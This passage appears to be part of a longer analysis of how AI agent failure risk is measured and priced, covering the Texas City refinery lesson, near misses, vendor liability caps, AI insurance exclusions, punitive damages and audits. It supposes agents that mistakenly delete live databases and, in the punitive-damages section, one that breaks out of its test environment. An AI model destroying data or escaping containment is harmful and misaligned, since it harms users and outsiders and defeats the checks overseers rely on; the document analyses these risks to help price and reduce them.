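Grades and reputation both depend on having something to measure, and minor failures are an easy choice because they are common. The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, is the standard warning against relying on them. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Some of it escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

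BP appointed an independent panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five US refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which depends on things like the condition of equipment and the accuracy of instruments. Personal injuries come mostly from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, and measures that prevent these, such as getting workers to hold the handrail, do not fix problems like a faulty level gauge.

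The explosion shows that a large company can judge safety by the wrong measure for years, even when it has every reason to prevent explosions. We can't estimate from one case how often a good injury record hides a serious hazard, because nobody appoints a panel to study a refinery with few injuries and no explosion.

### When minor and severe accidents share causes

BP made a mistake that had long been respectable in safety management. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a serious injury. Safety managers often draw this as a pyramid and conclude that preventing accidents at the bottom will prevent a proportional number at the top.

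That conclusion requires the accidents to have the same causes. Heinrich's ratio applied to accidents of the same kind, for which shared causes are plausible. If a worker trips on a loose cable 330 times, it is largely luck whether he stumbles or breaks a hip, and fixing the cable prevents both. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) tested the idea of common causes on British railways and found that only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency between near misses, accidents with damage, and accidents with injuries or deaths. Linda Bellamy (2015), who analysed about 23,000 accidents in the Netherlands, concluded that minor accidents can help prevent severe ones, but only within the same category of hazard. Data on minor falls from ladders are therefore useful for preventing fatal falls from ladders, but of little use for preventing explosions.

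Assuming a fixed ratio of minor errors to severe failures can mislead users. The agent in the earlier example makes a minor error in one task out of five and destroys data in one out of 100,000. Suppose the developer removes 90% of the minor errors, and a third of the severe failures have the same causes as the minor ones. Minor errors fall to one task in 50, but severe failures fall by only 30%, to about one in 143,000. A user who assumed a fixed ratio would expect one severe failure in a million tasks, about a seventh of the actual rate.

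Nobody has measured this one-third for agents. It could be higher than in a refinery, because a single model produces both an agent's small mistakes and its large ones, while a refinery's handrails and pressure valves have little in common. The evidence from tests of agents is mixed. More accurate agents also broke fewer rules, but OpenAI's training against one form of data loss did not protect against a closely related one. Even failures that look alike may therefore need to be measured separately.

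### Near misses mistaken for success

The Texas City refinery had relevant warnings before the explosion. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent system had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and that most previous start-ups had involved high liquid levels in the tower. These events involved the right category of hazard but had ended without a disaster, and the refinery did not investigate them.

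Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied why people ignore such warnings. In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. They rated the manager about the same when the mission escaped disaster only by luck as when it went well, although the manager in the lucky version had made the same decisions as in a version where the mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather that could destroy it. Those who knew that the rover had survived similar weather before were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone had been given the same probability of failure.

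When nobody knows the failure rate, each safe outcome is some evidence that it is low, so taking comfort from survival can be reasonable. The participants in the rover experiment already knew the probability, so the earlier escapes should not have changed their decision. An agent's user usually has some idea of the failure rate but doesn't know it exactly. Suppose an agent tries to delete a live database by mistake, but the command fails because another program happens to have locked the file. A user who reads the log learns that the agent might delete live data, which is much more informative than the fact that the data survived.

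Near misses with agents are easier to collect than near misses in a refinery, where managers depend on workers to report them. A provider can search its records for deletions that failed. If luck stops a fraction *f* of the mistaken attempts and the provider finds *M* near misses, the expected number of actual losses is

*M*(1 − *f*)/*f*.

If luck stops nine in ten attempts, the provider with 18 near misses should expect about two lost databases among the same users. If luck stops only half, it should expect 18. The provider may not know how often luck stops an attempt, but it can investigate the 18 near misses and fix their cause, as BP could have done with the eight earlier releases at Texas City.

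## Insurance, contracts and audits

A provider that expects its agent to destroy two databases decides in its terms of service who will pay for them, before any customer has lost anything. Insurers can then charge for the remaining risk or refuse to cover it. If sellers bear little of the harm from rare severe failures, we would expect their contracts to leave most of the loss with the customer.

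### What sellers agree to pay

The table compares the terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Anysphere (the maker of Cursor) offer business customers. An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of someone else's claim.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anysphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the seller will pay | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months |
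| Lost profits | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Lost data | Not mentioned by name | Excluded, in a list of indirect losses | Excluded, even if the loss is direct |
| Gross negligence lifts the cap | Yes | No such exception | Yes |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |

The Anthropic column is based on Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the Anysphere column on Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, both as of November 2026. The OpenAI column is based on the agreement OpenAI published in May 2025. OpenAI's version for US government buyers, approved in April 2026, has the same cap. OpenAI's newer standard agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms. The newer agreement still excluded indirect losses in July, according to ConductAtlas'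 *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages*.

If an agent that costs a company $200 a month destroys $100,000 worth of its data, a cap of one year's fees limits the seller's payment to $2,400, or 2.4% of the loss. The company could recover the full amount only if it spent more than $8,300 a month. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which apply to people who sign up for Cursor without a business agreement, set a lower cap of six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. A user who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. The customer may get nothing if the contract excludes the lost data.

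The sellers also make customers responsible for supervision. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, hold users responsible for what the company's agents do on their behalf and for overseeing them in a way that suits the possible consequences. Anysphere's customers accept all risks, including data loss, if they let Cursor run code without approval. Anthropic leaves customers to decide when a person should review the output. In Anthropic's experiment, however, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so a duty to supervise may not prevent much damage.

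Silent failures are even harder to claim for. Anysphere requires customers to bring federal claims within one year of the event and state claims within two. A company that discovers in the third year that an agent entered a false figure would be too late. Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so other customers may never learn of a failure that led to a payment.

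These limits do not bind outsiders, who never signed the contract. The drivers who found no record of their bookings after the PocketOS deletion could in principle sue any of the companies involved. But US courts often refuse to award compensation for purely financial losses that one stranger negligently causes another. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires customers to indemnify it against outsiders' claims about applications the customers build on its models, and the cap does not limit that duty. The government version omits this duty, partly because federal law restricts open-ended promises by agencies.

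### Why a low cap does not prove underpricing

Most software companies, not just sellers of AI, exclude liability for indirect losses. ConductAtlas found similar clauses in 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks. The exclusions therefore do not show that AI companies consider their agents unusually dangerous.

The customer may also be the right party to bear some of the loss. In the earlier example of a user who runs 5,000 tasks a year, lost data costs an average of $5,000 a year. Full compensation would cost the seller more than twice the $2,400 it receives in fees. A backup that the agent cannot reach would prevent most of that loss, but only the customer can decide to keep one, and a customer with a right to full compensation would have less reason to do so.

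But this argument covers only the risk that customers control. The seller chooses how to train the agent and whether the agent asks before deleting a database, and the cap greatly weakens the seller's legal incentive to make those choices well. The contract terms show that the seller's expected legal losses are small, but a failure can also damage its reputation, so whether the failure is underpriced also depends on how many customers would leave.

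The sellers are more generous with copyright. All three indemnify business customers against certain intellectual property claims, without applying the annual cap. A customer usually cannot tell whether generated code copies someone else's work, so the indemnity guarantees a hidden quality. Sellers may offer it because they chose the training data and would probably have to defend the same lawsuits anyway, whereas they have no similar control over which databases customers connect to an agent.

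### The new insurance exclusions

A customer that cannot recover a loss from the seller may turn to its own insurer. Most businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs, such as libel. In the United States, many insurers use standard wording written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO). In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI.

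Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association of insurance agents, describes three exclusions. The first removes cover for injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to policies for finished products and completed work. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of the third form, defines generative AI as a machine-based system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code, a definition that fits almost any AI agent.

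*What construction companies should know*, an alert from the insurance broker Gallagher, warns that the broadest form of the exclusion may apply even if AI is only one contributing factor. For example, if an agent schedules a lift inspection for the wrong month and a worn cable then injures a visitor, the building's owner could lose cover even though the cable was also at fault.

These exclusions matter less for lost databases, because standard general liability policies do not count electronic data as tangible property and so would usually not have covered a deletion anyway. According to the law firm Fenwick, businesses have instead relied on cyber policies for data breaches and on technology errors and omissions policies, which cover liability for faulty software. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors and omissions policies and for two kinds of policy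 that protect managers. It applies to the use of AI by any person or entity, so a company could lose cover because of a supplier's agent.

Nobody knows yet how many insurers use the exclusions. Smart Insurance AI (2026), a blog, reports that AIG, Great American and Berkley have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, but an insurer can obtain permission without using it. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the insurance start-up Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt ISO's exclusions immediately. His company sells cover for the excluded claims, so he had an interest in predicting wide adoption. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were filing to use the forms, but Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, did not know how many insurers had adopted them.

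Insurers may also be worried about intellectual property and privacy claims. Insurance Journal cites a Gallagher study in which AI-related lawsuits rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, with patent, copyright and privacy claims prominent among them. An insurer that expects many copyright suits has reason to exclude generative AI even if agents never destroy data.

### Policies written for AI failures

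Other insurers see the gap as an opportunity, and their policies differ in what triggers a payment. Testudo planned to cover businesses whose use of generative AI harms other people, including through financial loss, injury, property damage or disclosure of private data. Such a policy might have covered compensation PocketOS owed to car rental firms, but not the loss of its own database. Testudo did not plan to insure AI developers, who already have errors and omissions policies, or to require time-consuming audits.

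Big I also mentions generative AI cover from the reinsurer Munich Re and from Armilla, which writes policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, paying when a system performs below a level agreed in advance. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Armilla's policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% at its first assessment to 85%.

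Insurance that pays out when an agent's accuracy falls works well for frequent errors, because the insurer can measure accuracy beforehand and the customer can show the drop. It does not work for rare disasters. If an agent with 95% accuracy starts to destroy data once in 100,000 tasks, its accuracy falls only to 94.999%, so the customer could lose everything without receiving a payment. Cover for severe failures has to depend on the damage, which makes it harder to price.

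### Pooling losses and sharing models

An insurer can learn about rare failures much faster than a buyer. Suppose it covers 10,000 companies, each of which expects to lose $100,000 worth of data once in 20 years. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about 500 losses a year, and in 95% of years the number will be between about 455 and 545. It can charge each company a little over $5,000 a year and be fairly confident of covering its claims.

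The insurer can also compare agents. If half of its customers used an agent with half the failure rate of the agent the rest used, the first group would make about 125 claims a year and the second about 250. The insurer would see the difference within a year, whereas a single user would need about 940 years with each agent. The insurer could then charge users of the safer agent less.

This works much less well if the companies' agents share a model. Suppose the average loss is the same, but it comes from a single fault that occurs in one year out of 20 and affects all 10,000 customers at once. The insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in the bad one. Signing up more customers makes the bad year worse instead of averaging out the losses. If the insurer has to keep $1 billion available, at a cost of 8% a year, each customer's premium rises from the $5,000 needed to cover the expected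 loss to $13,000. Many customers would decline at that price, even though the insurer was not overcharging them.

The insurer also has no long record from which to estimate how often such a year will come. Even ten years without a loss would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an annual chance of up to 26%. At 26%, the expected loss would be $26,000 per customer instead of $5,000. No model has been in use for nearly ten years. An insurer can reduce its exposure by limiting each payment or by covering users of several different models, although different models may share faults too.

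Refusing to insure a risk is therefore a reasonable response to not knowing its size, and does not show that sellers pay too little for it. Lam argues that without exclusions, an insurer might refuse to cover the customer at all. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may charge for AI risks instead of excluding them. She added that broad exclusions could make a policy unattractive to businesses that use AI everywhere.

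Exclusions could even increase the pressure on sellers. A company that knows it has no cover has more reason to pay for a reliable agent or to restrict what the agent can do. But if it overlooks the exclusion, it will take the same risks as before and discover that it is uninsured after a loss.

### Firms that cannot pay

Even with no contract limiting its liability, a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders. If the possible harm exceeds its assets, the firm treats the harm as if it equalled those assets, so it takes too few precautions. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

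Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm to outsiders, and a safeguard costing $1 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year. But a company with $20 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by only $100,000, and the company will not build the safeguard. If the law makes the company pay for all harm regardless of fault, the safeguard pays for itself only when the company has at least $200 million in assets.

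A negligence rule does better in this example. If courts hold the company liable only if it lacks the safeguard, building the safeguard removes the whole 1% chance of losing its assets. The company will then build it if it has at least $100 million in assets. But courts must know which safeguards to expect, and they may not if even the developer has not yet discovered the failure.

A contractual cap on liability has much the same effect on customers' claims. If a developer with billions of dollars owes each customer at most $2,400, it has no more legal reason to protect their data than a firm with only $2,400 per customer to lose. Its wealth matters mainly to outsiders, whose claims the cap does not limit.

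Compulsory insurance is one remedy. If the small company had to insure the full $1 billion, an insurer that could verify the safeguard would cut the annual premium by about $5 million, making the $1 million expense worthwhile. If the insurer could not verify the safeguard, it would charge the same premium either way, and the company would have no reason to build it. The company might also be unable to find an insurer willing to cover $1 billion.

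### Punitive damages before a catastrophe

Some possible AI disasters would cause more damage than any developer or insurer could pay for, so nobody could collect compensation afterwards. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposes that courts charge developers for this risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases where the developer can still pay. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them even when the developer was neither malicious nor reckless.

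The calculation is simple in principle. If *U* is the expected uninsurable harm per year and *N* is the expected number of smaller, related cases per year, each case should carry an additional award of

*U*/*N*.

Suppose an agent has a one in 50,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, so the expected harm, *U*, is $1 million a year. If a related but smaller failure happens once every five years, *N* is 0.2 and each case should carry $5 million in punitive damages. The developer then expects to pay $1 million a year for the larger risk and will adopt any precaution that reduces that bill by more than it costs, so a regulator doesn't have to decide which precaution is best.

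A practical objection is that courts could not calculate the award. The developer may have no good estimate of *U* or *N*, and a jury would have to rely on experts whose estimates differ by factors of a thousand. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller failure did $100,000 of harm, the developer would pay at most about $900,000 in punitive damages instead of $5 million.

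The smaller cases must also be a good guide to the larger risk. As with the injuries and explosions at Texas City, a developer could prevent the failures that lead to lawsuits, and so pay less, without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil's proposal is strongest where a small failure could easily have been a large one, such as when an agent breaks out of its test environment but does little damage.

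Existing contracts and insurance would also be obstacles to punitive damages. OpenAI, Anthropic and Anysphere all exclude exemplary (punitive) damages from what customers can normally claim, so mainly outsiders could obtain the awards. ISO has written a separate insurance exclusion for punitive damages, with a proposed start date of January 2026, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). A small developer without insurance for a $5 million award might go bankrupt, the problem Shavell described. Weil recognises this difficulty and supports requiring developers to carry insurance.

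None of this rules out smaller awards. Charging a developer for a fifth of the catastrophic risk it creates would still give it more reason to take care than charging it for none. It would also encourage developers to estimate that risk so they could contest an exaggerated figure in court.

### What an audit would tell a buyer

An audit could give buyers, insurers and courts the failure rates they lack, but most existing audits don't measure them. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI gives customers a copy of an independent auditor's report if they ask in writing, at most once a year. The report evaluates the company's security policies and controls, not how often its agents destroy data. Customers must also keep the report confidential, so they cannot use it to warn or reassure others.

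Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, forbids customers from sharing benchmark results unless they include everything needed to repeat the tests. This discourages misleading comparisons, but it could also prevent a company that tested the agent on private data from sharing its results.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and a customer could not sue a company for ignoring it.

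Two developers can both pass an audit of internal controls even if their agents have very different failure rates. Suppose both record every deletion, investigate the serious ones and report them to the board, as the audit requires. One developer's agent destroys data once in 100,000 tasks and the other's once in a million.

The auditor would have to count destroyed databases to reveal the difference. If each developer's agent handles ten million tasks a day, a month of records would contain about 3,000 destroyed databases for one agent and 300 for the other. The auditor could publish both numbers along with the number of tasks, the model version and the agents' permissions. The count would still miss most silent failures and much of the harm to outsiders.

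Buyers can apply this standard to any audit regime, including those under Illinois's SB 315 and California's 2026 laws on AI auditors. A report that a developer has followed its own safety plan is useful to a regulator, but it doesn't give buyers a failure rate. As with restaurant hygiene grades, a published result can influence buyers only if it measures something they care about and reaches them before they choose.

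Buyers might not need to read the audit if an insurer does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. If an insurer knew the two failure rates in the example, it could charge a company with 5,000 tasks a year about $5,000 to cover the first agent and $500 to cover the second, before adding its own expenses. The company could tell from the two quotes which agent was safer, even if the developers kept their records private.
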